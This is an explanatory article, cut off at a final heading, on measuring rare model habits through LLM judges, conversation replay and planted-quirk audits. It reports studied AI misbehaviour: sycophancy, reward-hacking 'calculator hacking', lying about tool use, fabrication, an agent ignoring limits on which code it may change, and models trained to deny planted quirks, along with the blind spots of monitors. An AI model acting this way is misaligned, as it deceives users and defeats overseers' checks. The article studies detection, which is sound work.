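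In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 for responses that might lead users to false beliefs, or to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for these effects in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations.

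The clusters also showed that, in conversations about conspiracies against the user, Claude had a habit of backing the user's claims with emphatic phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Nobody had to think of these phrases beforehand, and a developer could now search for them.

In the validation, more than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A judge that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

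Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures a single habit, sycophancy, in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't. Anthropic used these patterns to create training scenarios for its next models. Those models were less sycophantic in later tests, but Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new data.

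### When most flags are wrong

Sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations is common enough for an imperfect judge to measure. Rare habits are much harder. Take one that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and a judge that catches 80 percent of real cases (its sensitivity, another name for recall) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of all other responses (its false-positive rate). In a million responses:

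- Real cases: 100, of which the judge flags 80
- Other responses: 999,900, of which the judge flags about 1,000
- Precision: 80 ÷ (80 + 1,000) ≈ 7.4 percent

The judge flags only one clean response in a thousand, but more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. If the habit occurred in 9 percent of responses, about 99 percent of the flags would be correct. A judge can therefore do very well on a test set where the habit is common and still produce mostly false alarms in production, where it is rare.

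The false flags also hide changes over time. If the habit doubles, real flags go from 80 to 160 while false ones stay at about 1,000, so the total rises by just 7 percent. In principle, a developer can correct for this:

actual prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, the formula gives the right answer, 10 per 100,000. But if the developer thinks the false-positive rate is 0.09 percent when it is really 0.1 percent, the formula gives 22.5 per 100,000. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 responses known to be free of the habit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* makes the same point about signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, which are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably.

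A second judge that reads only the flagged responses can help a lot if it doesn't repeat the first judge's mistakes. In the table, we assume that the second judge keeps 90 percent of the real cases.

| Check | Real cases kept | False flags left | Precision | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge only | 80 | 1,000 | 7% | 20 |
| Second judge rejects 95% of false flags | 72 | 50 | 59% | 28 |
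| Second judge rejects 50% of false flags | 72 | 500 | 13% | 28 |

The last row shows what might happen if the second judge were the same model with a slightly different prompt. Each stage also loses some real cases. The small model that screened conversations for Sharma and colleagues kept almost 90 percent of the relevant ones, and the larger model could not recover the rest.

People can also check the flags. If someone reads a random 200 of the first judge's 1,080 flags, about 15 should be real, which gives an estimate of 80 real cases among all the flags, with a margin of error of about 35. This is more practical than measuring the false-positive rate directly. A developer who used the second judge in the middle row could have people read all 122 remaining flags. But recall is as hard to estimate as it is for text search, because the 20 missed cases are only about one in 50,000 of the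 unflagged responses. To estimate recall, a developer needs a test set in which the real cases are already known.

Clustering is another way to handle false flags. If the 1,000 mistakes have 50 different causes, each cause produces about 20 flags, and a cluster of 80 real cases will stand out. Mistakes with a shared cause also form large clusters, but those are useful to know about. For each cluster of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with a model's ratings of how concerning the conversations were. They found that the classifiers had often flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful.

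### Habits that users enjoy

Checking the flagged conversations cannot recover those that a mood filter never selected. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) suggests that such a filter would miss most failures. The study used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users received free access in return for allowing publication. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79 percent of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12 percent, and the rest were mixed.

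Sheahan's method would probably miss less than 79 percent of failures, since its judges also look for subtle changes in tone. In the WildChat sample, 63 percent of conversations consisted of a single exchange, which gave the user no chance to react. Among longer conversations, 50 percent of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-exchange prompts. They report that failures became much rarer but stayed mostly invisible, which was almost inevitable because there was no later user message to reveal them.

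Some faults even please users. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, which fits what happened with the flattering GPT-4o update. A developer can avoid missing such faults by having the judge look for a specific habit instead of the user's mood, as Anthropic did with sycophancy, but it must already suspect the habit. A developer without a particular habit in mind can ask the judge an open question about a random sample of responses, but a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one instance of a habit that occurs in 10 of every 100,000.

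### Habits that the judge doesn't recognise

A judge can also miss a fault even when shown a clear example. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to fix software bugs but looked up the correct fix in the project's history with a command called "git log". When the researchers showed such a step to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report explaining the trick.

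A model may find its own habits even harder to judge, because the training that produced a goblin metaphor could also lead it to rate the metaphor as good writing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used an OpenAI model to compare 15 models from four companies, and concede that it may have been "marking its own homework". When they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking is therefore unlikely to result from a quirk of one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share the first judge's preferences. In Anthropic's guidance study, Claude judged Claude, and staff checked a small subset of the results by hand. Neither the repeat with o3 nor the hand check shows how often a judge overlooks its own habits. A judge from another company would be a better test, though privacy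 rules limit where a developer can send its users' conversations.

Agreement between judges also depends on what they are given to read. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label whether the same conversations had failed and how visibly. The two judges agreed on 86 percent of labels when they read the transcripts, and on 94 percent when they read short reports of signals that models had already tagged, such as a user expressing frustration. Potts and Sudhof chose the second version, but the judges may have agreed more because the same short report left them less to disagree about, not because they were more accurate.

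Sharma and colleagues had a simpler problem with wording. They asked the judge for conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged ones in which users made Claude call them "Master". This reversed relationship was the second most common of the five kinds in the resulting clusters. The team noticed the mistake because the clusters described what the judge had flagged.

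Zhong and colleagues avoid asking a judge what is wrong at all. Their tool, Hodoscope, has a model summarise each of an agent's actions, embeds the summaries and places them on a map. For each point on the map it then calculates

difference = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

where a group might be all the actions of one model. People look at the areas where one group stands out and decide whether the behaviour is a problem. This is much like a rate ratio, but for meanings instead of words. It led the team to a flaw in Commit0, a programming test in which agents could copy the answers from a project's history. After the test's maintainers removed that history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50 to 18.8 percent.

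In three test cases, a person following Hodoscope's suggested order would on average have reached a confirmed problem within four actions, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. Adding descriptions of the discovered behaviour to the prompts of weaker judges made them more accurate, so people can use what they find with Hodoscope to write better prompts for judges.

However, these problems were much more common than most quirks. In one test case, "git log" made up 2 percent of a model's actions, 200 times the rate of 10 per 100,000 in the example. The comparison also misses any habit that all the groups share. If two models both overuse "delve", for example, comparing them won't reveal it. The team tested Hodoscope on agents' tool calls, so it may work less well on the tone of a conversation.

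### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't repeat Sheahan's study because the conversations are private and the published examples are paraphrases without prevalence figures. Anthropic's conversations are private too, but Sharma and colleagues released their prompts and rating scales, and Huang and colleagues released their list of values with frequencies. Others can at least try the same questions on different data. Potts and Sudhof's study is the easiest to check because its conversations and code are public, but the conversations come from models that are now several years old.

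As a partial solution, Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used a language-model judge to estimate how often each of 19 kinds of bad behaviour occurred. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were on average within a factor of about three of the production rates. For the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others.

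Outsiders can run the first half of this procedure, but only OpenAI could compare the results with production. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both sets of conversations, the two rates will match even though both are wrong. The method is also too coarse for small quirks, because an error of a factor of three is larger than the 2.75-fold rise in mentions of goblins that followed the launch of GPT-5.1.

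## Replaying real conversations on a new model

A judge can find any difference in wording between last month's logs and this month's, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model or its users caused it. Both tend to change at a launch, when people bring harder tasks and try new features. Replay keeps the users' words the same, so a difference between the models' answers can't come from them. The developer takes conversations that people had with the old model, deletes the last answer in each and has the new model write another.

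In this invented example, a developer launches a new model on 1 April, and requests for advice rise from a quarter to half of traffic in the same month. The table gives the share of responses that end with a needless offer.

| | Coding | Advice | March conversations (75% coding) | April conversations (50% coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| New model | 3% | 15% | 6% | 9% |

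The logs show only the overall rates, 4 percent in March and 9 percent in April, a ratio of 2.25. Replaying the March conversations on the new model gives 6 percent, so the model accounts for a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) and the users for another 1.5 (9 ÷ 6). Reweighting by topic would give the same answer here, but only because someone had labelled the topics. Replay needs no labels and also controls for things nobody thought to label, such as the user's mood.

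An A/B test is the other way to give two models similar users. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with GPT-5.2, says that GPT-5.2 was deceptive 1.6 percent of the time in A/B-test traffic from before its release, significantly less than GPT-5.1. Unlike replay, an A/B test shows how people respond to the new model, but it also exposes them to a model that the developer hasn't finished checking.

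### The five steps

Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. Three of the team had published a first account in December 2025, under the name "production evaluations". The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample prefixes. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, Y. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
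2. Regenerate the next response. Have the candidate model, X, answer each prefix in conditions as close as possible to production.
3. Audit for new behaviours. Run an automated search of X's responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. Estimate prevalence. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a judge prompt for each kind, and count.
5. Check after release. Run the same judges on X's real traffic and see whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts came.

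The quantity in step 4 is the simulated rate. For a category of behaviour *c*,

*r*<sub>c</sub>(X→Y) = the probability that X's response to a prefix from Y's traffic shows *c*

The arrow points from the model that writes the response to the model whose users supplied the prefix. In the table above, *r*(new→old) is 6 percent. *r*<sub>c</sub>(X) is the rate when X is actually in use, and the developer uses the simulated rate to forecast it.

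Each replay covers a single response. If GPT-5.4 generates a new fifth answer in a conversation, the first four are still GPT-5.2's, and the replay doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found that it didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. That may not hold for every habit. A model that has already made two goblin jokes in a conversation is probably more likely to make a third, and replay misses this effect because the earlier answers come from the old model.

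Replayed conversations also don't look like tests, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects one. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1 percent of replayed ones and at least 98.9 percent of those from every group of conventional tests. It seemed to identify the tests by obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

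### Calculator hacking and the search for new behaviours

The best evidence for step 3 is calculator hacking, GPT-5.1's use of its web browser as a calculator. If a user asked for 18 percent of 2,450, for example, the model might send the calculation to the browser, get 441 back and behave as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developer wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model gained by not having to cite sources, though the card doesn't explain further. The card counts the behaviour as deceptive because the model misrepresents what it did.

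*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, and that in that model it was more common than any other misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's comparison of its GPT-5-series models. GPT-5's logs would not have revealed the habit, because it was new, but they did contain the kind of question that triggered it. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5's conversations on GPT-5.1, the new model produced the behaviour and the automated audit detected it.

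The team already knew about calculator hacking when it ran this test, so the result shows only that replay would have surfaced the habit. Williams and colleagues accept that one relatively common behaviour is limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is. They had no other case to test it on, because this was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT across these launches.

The team gives little detail about how the auditing pipeline reads responses, but defines what counts as a discovery in the appendices. The pipeline proposes a new type of misbehaviour, and an independent adjudication determines whether it fits an existing category. If it doesn't, and the adjudication approves it, the team writes a judge for the new type and counts its cases in the whole sample.

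Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in production, the team registered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 0.003 percent or more of its ChatGPT traffic. The audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none, as predicted.

### How much an empty search can show

Finding nothing in a sample doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of responses, the chance that *n* independent responses contain no case is

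(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* responses falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So a developer that finds no cases can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no cases in 100,000 responses, the limit is 3 per 100,000, or 0.003 percent.

The registered threshold was almost the same, 0.00286 percent, but Williams and colleagues used a larger sample and a stricter requirement for detection. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 700,000 conversations would put the upper limit at about 0.00043 percent. But they assumed that the audit would detect a new type only if the sample contained at least ten cases. They also allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5 percent chance that any of them would have fewer than ten cases, which allows a 0.5 percent chance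 for each type. A type expected to produce 20 cases has about a 0.5 percent chance of producing fewer than ten, so the threshold is 20 ÷ 700,000, or 0.00286 percent.

The same standard of 20 expected cases is harder to meet before release because the sample is smaller. The team had about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 to replay on GPT-5.4, so a behaviour would have to occur in at least 10 of every 100,000 conversations to meet it. OpenAI gives about 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest measurable rate. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average and none 37 percent of the time.

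The calculation also assumes that the audit never misses a type with ten or more cases. If it overlooked half of all cases at random, the threshold would double, to about 5.7 per 100,000. If it did not classify a type as misbehaviour at all, no sample would be large enough to detect that type.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a rough test of this second kind of failure, though with a different monitor and on the company's internal coding agents. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, using a prompt that describes known categories of misalignment. Staff removed one category at a time from the prompt and reran the monitor on examples of it. Without that category's description, the monitor still rated 95 percent of the severity-3 examples at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed more than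 half of these cases.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Step 4 is easier to test because the developer can compare each forecast with what happened. Williams and colleagues drew their 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine cover dishonesty and related behaviour. One of those nine, "confirmation hacking", is close to a quirk. The model asks for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task.

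The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the replay software, and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. These forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, although the model was already in use. (The team describes the first registration as coming before the release, but the system card is dated 5 March, and the measurement window, which was meant to open seven days after release, opened on 12 March. It makes little difference, since neither set of forecasts drew on the outcomes.)

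The table gives some of the results per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replaying conversations correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have inferred from the old model's logs. It also predicted most of the drop in needless confirmations. But it predicted that fabrication would halve when it rose, and it was badly wrong about calculator hacking.

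Replay's most favourable result was in predicting whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall. Over the three launches, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent). The baseline, a set of deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in its system cards, got 7 right (54 percent). Three of the baseline's six misses were ties on extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no unsafe answers from any of the models. Failing to detect a change is a weakness in the baseline, but it differs from predicting the wrong direction. Without extremism, replay got 9 out of 10 right and the baseline got 7. A developer also can't know beforehand which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. Over all 27 cases, replay got 20 right and the baseline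 got 16.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others, and any forecast that gets the common and rare ones roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that simply assumes GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

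The registered comparison points the same way. It scored each forecast *p* by how surprising it made the outcome, *K* cases in *N* conversations:

score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

A lower score is better. The team had predicted that replay would beat the assumption of no change, but replay's average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Three categories account for most of the difference. Replay scored much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and its better score on lying about tools offset a little less than two thirds of that deficit.

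Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. But the old rate assumes no change, so it is necessarily wrong in the categories that changed, and the 8 out of 11 overstates how well replay does. They are right that a developer cares most about large changes. To act on a forecast, though, the developer must be able to tell a real change from an error in the simulation, and with these forecasts it often couldn't have.

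Replay also scored better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected errors after seeing the outcomes, so it does not count this as a confirmed prediction.

### Why the calculator forecast failed

For calculator hacking, the replay forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast implied that the habit had nearly disappeared. Instead, it became three times as common as it had been in GPT-5.2, so assuming no change would have been wrong only by a factor of three.

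A forecast can fail because the new model's users behave differently from the old model's, or because the replay differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two with a second replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own production traffic:

forecast ÷ actual rate = [*r*(5.4→5.2) ÷ *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) ÷ *r*(5.4)]

The first factor measures the error from the prefixes, because it compares two sets of prefixes using the same model and simulated environment. The second measures the error from the environment by comparing the simulation with production on the same kind of traffic. These errors can offset each other. If the prefixes halve the estimate and the environment doubles it, the forecast looks exactly right despite both errors.

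The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have made the forecast for the calculator habit at least eight times too low (21 ÷ 2.5). That habit may have been especially sensitive to the environment because it depends on a browser tool that works just as it does in ChatGPT.

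This is fairly good news for replay, since a developer can fix its own software but can't stop its users from changing. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed it, but they don't report any new ChatGPT forecasts made after the fix. In April 2026, OpenAI still called the pipeline "experimental", because GPT-5.4's replayed and real rates differed on the same kind of traffic. According to the card, OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from the conversations made some answers look like fabrications when they weren't.

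Programming agents are harder to simulate, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the tools. It could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only connections to network services. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulation 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

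OpenAI used this kind of simulation to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 before release, having both models continue the same internal coding sessions. This finds quirks better than comparing a replay with old production rates, because flaws in the simulation affect both models and should largely cancel out. Staff grouped the flagged sessions by the user's situation and what the model had done wrong. Some groups were significantly more common with GPT-5.5, including ones in which it treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor, but these are recurring, unintended habits that a keyword search would not find.

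### Replay without private logs

Outsiders can replay public conversations such as those in WildChat, but the forecasts are less accurate. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9 percent of the time, only modestly better than chance.

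Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to detect without it. When the judges couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for dishonesty and related categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These errors matter less to an outsider who wants to know whether a new model has a habit that an older one lacks. Both models can answer the same WildChat prompts, and a large difference between them would be informative even if neither model's rate matched its rate in production. But the prompts have to include whatever triggers the habit. WildChat's users weren't using ChatGPT's current personalities, so an outsider looking for the goblins would have had to guess that a system prompt was involved and add one.

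### Would replay have caught the goblins?

OpenAI hasn't reported using replay to look for goblins, so we have to infer whether it would have revealed them from what is known about both. The goblins would have had to appear in the replayed responses, and someone would have had to notice them.

A replay would probably have shown the increase in "goblin". If, as assumed earlier, the word occurred in 10 of every 100,000 responses before GPT-5.1 and 27.5 after it, and the old and new models each answered the same 200,000 prefixes, it would appear in about 20 of the old model's responses and 55 of the new one's. The *z* for that difference is about 4.0, which is enough to confirm an increase in a word someone already suspected, but a scan of 100,000 words needs 5.03.

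The habit would have been easier to detect in GPT-5.4. Judging by the personality figures, mentions of goblins became about four and a half times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the starting rate was again 10 per 100,000, the count would go from 20 to 90 and *z* would be about 6.7, so a scan would find the word even if nobody suspected it. Splitting the replays by personality would make the pattern obvious. Nerdy conversations would make up about 5,000 of the 200,000, and on the same assumptions the number mentioning goblins would go from one or two to about 60. Both methods require the replay to keep each user's personality prompt.

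Replay would also have settled some questions that OpenAI's production counts left open. Both models would have been answering the same people under the same prompt, so Halloween, a popular new game or the tastes of people who choose Nerdy could not have explained the rise. The developer could then have replayed the Nerdy conversations without the personality prompt to see how much of the habit remained. These tests would not have identified the reward signal responsible, but they would have shown staff before the launch that the new model itself had changed.

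The audit as OpenAI ran it would probably have missed the goblins, however. OpenAI says that it looked only for new *misaligned* behaviours, and using a goblin as a metaphor is not deceptive. The audit found no new types of misaligned behaviour in a sample of GPT-5.4 traffic from 12 to 26 March 2026, but those conversations almost certainly contained many goblins. Users were already complaining about them, and OpenAI was withdrawing the Nerdy personality. The result was correct by the audit's own rules, but a developer would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model had no new habits.

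The audit was limited by what it was asked to find, and OpenAI notes that the method could be used to simulate any property of a model in use. To look for verbal tics, a developer could run the vocabulary scan on the replayed responses. A developer could also keep one set of prefixes and replay it on every new model. If a habit grows a little with each release, as the goblin mentions seem to have done, comparing each model only with the one before it might miss the change, but comparing it with a model from a year earlier would reveal it.

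## Controlled tests on models with planted quirks

OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type of misaligned behaviour, but nobody has a complete list of the model's habits, so the result doesn't show what the audit missed. To measure how much a method misses, researchers train a known habit, called a planted quirk, into a model and check whether the method reports it. If the method reports the habit in 30 of 40 such models, its recall is 75 percent. Running the method on models with no planted quirk gives its false alarm rate.

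The easiest way to plant a quirk is to describe it in a system prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is closer to how real quirks arise. Researchers usually fine-tune an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the model's own weights stay fixed. They can train it on examples of the behaviour or on documents that describe it, and this choice strongly affects the results.

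### Comparing two models' answers

Replay gives a developer pairs of answers to the same prompts, but someone still has to notice how the answers differ. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, hand that job to language models:

1. Group the prompts by topic and have both models answer them.
2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and have it write a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
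3. Show another language model the hypothesis and one answer to a fresh prompt, without revealing which model wrote it. This judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model rather than the other.
4. Keep the hypothesis if the scores separate the two models better than chance would explain.
5. Have a language model summarise the themes that recur in the surviving hypotheses.

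The team measures the separation with the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the first model scores higher than a random answer from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To allow for testing many hypotheses, the team uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts. This is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below 0.0004 with 135 hypotheses. If 108 of them pass, as happened in one experiment, Benjamini–Hochberg requires only that each have a p-value below 0.04, and about five of the 108 may be false.

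In the planted test, the team prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the persona. At least one surviving hypothesis matched the planted persona in all 144 runs, even on prompts written for other personas. The test was easy because the team had picked personas that show up clearly in open-ended text and because the instruction applied to every answer.

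Nearly every group of prompts produced a hypothesis that passed the statistical test, but only 65 percent of the groups produced one that named the planted persona. The hypotheses from the other groups mostly described related but vaguer traits. A hypothesis can therefore pass because it helps a judge tell two models apart, even if it doesn't describe what the researchers changed.

Pope and colleagues then examined three real modifications whose side effects nobody knew beforehand. In one, they edited ten individual facts in a Llama model's weights, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model began bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts, and often described entertainers as political figures. Standard yes-or-no personality questions had shown almost no change. Much like the goblins, this was an irrelevant subject that kept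 turning up, and here the researchers could match it to an edit they had made.

Results for a model that another team had trained to forget Harry Potter depended heavily on the prompts. No hypothesis passed on 135 groups of personality prompts, but about ten passed on 50 groups of prompts that ask for facts about people and other entities, because the model had become vaguer and less accurate. The third modification, training a Llama model on another model's reasoning, changed the model so much that most hypotheses passed.

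Generating and testing a hypothesis cost about $0.09, so running all 200 groups of prompts would cost about $18. The method is unlikely to find a rare quirk at that price. If a quirk appears in a share *q* of one model's answers and never in the other's, and nothing else distinguishes them, then

AUC = 0.5 + *q* ÷ 2

The weakest hypotheses that passed had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to a quirk in 14 percent of answers. A larger sample would lower that limit, but the quirk would also have to appear in the pairs shown to the language model that writes the hypotheses. At 33 goblins per 100,000 answers, the 4,000 pairs across all 200 groups would contain about one goblin.

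Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, ran a similar comparison on 1,000 prompts from WildChat. One test used a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, following earlier research. Their method detected the model's harmful advice, although this difference appeared in only 3.4 percent of 500 fresh test prompts. That is the rarest planted behaviour that any of these comparisons recovered, and it is still about a hundred times as common as the goblins in the example.

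The team also tested a model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Neither of the two methods they tried found this assumption. Both reported instead that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but was a side effect of the fine-tuning. The team then checked the answers and found that none of them put the assumption into words. Few WildChat prompts lead a model to reveal what it assumes about a user's gender, so no method based only on the answers could have found it.

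The comparison also works on released models. Kempf and colleagues found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. They confirmed this with a search pattern that matched 13.9 percent of the preview's answers and 0.7 percent of the stable version's. They cannot know which other differences they missed.

### Sending an agent to question the model

A developer can have another model look for a habit instead of waiting for ordinary prompts to trigger it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Some of the behaviours are serious, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Others look more like ordinary quirks, such as becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on or growing defensive about the dignity of inanimate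 objects.

The four ways combine two methods of planting the behaviour with two methods of training the models not to admit to it. To plant the behaviour, the team trained the models on either conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them to stop. One method used only transcripts from which a language model had removed the confessions. The other, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and produced models whose behaviour was harder to detect.

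The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could set system prompts and talk to the model being tested, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team compared 13 set-ups, running each one 16 times per model. The table gives some of the results.

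| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

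Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. Prefilling means writing the first words of its answer for it. These tools helped only when an auxiliary model generated a varied batch of prompts. On its own, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Honesty steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it answers, made results worse because the answers often described faults the model didn't have, which misled the agent.

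The agent also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries directly described the peppy model's rising enthusiasm, but the agent took this for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the general problem that a tool can find the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer.

How the team planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, but only 22.2 percent on models trained on demonstrations with KTO. On the latter, 9 of 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. With text completion, the best tool overall, the agent succeeded 86.6 percent of the time on the easiest group, probably because a model trained on documents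 about its own behaviour will write more of them when given raw text to continue.

Accidental quirks have no documents describing them, so the models trained on demonstrations are the better guide to finding them, and the overall figure of 58 percent is too optimistic. But developers don't train models to deny accidental quirks, so the training against confession may make this test harder than a search for one. The scoring is also generous, because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. All 56 models have a planted quirk, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a quirk in a model with nothing planted.

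### Asking the model about itself

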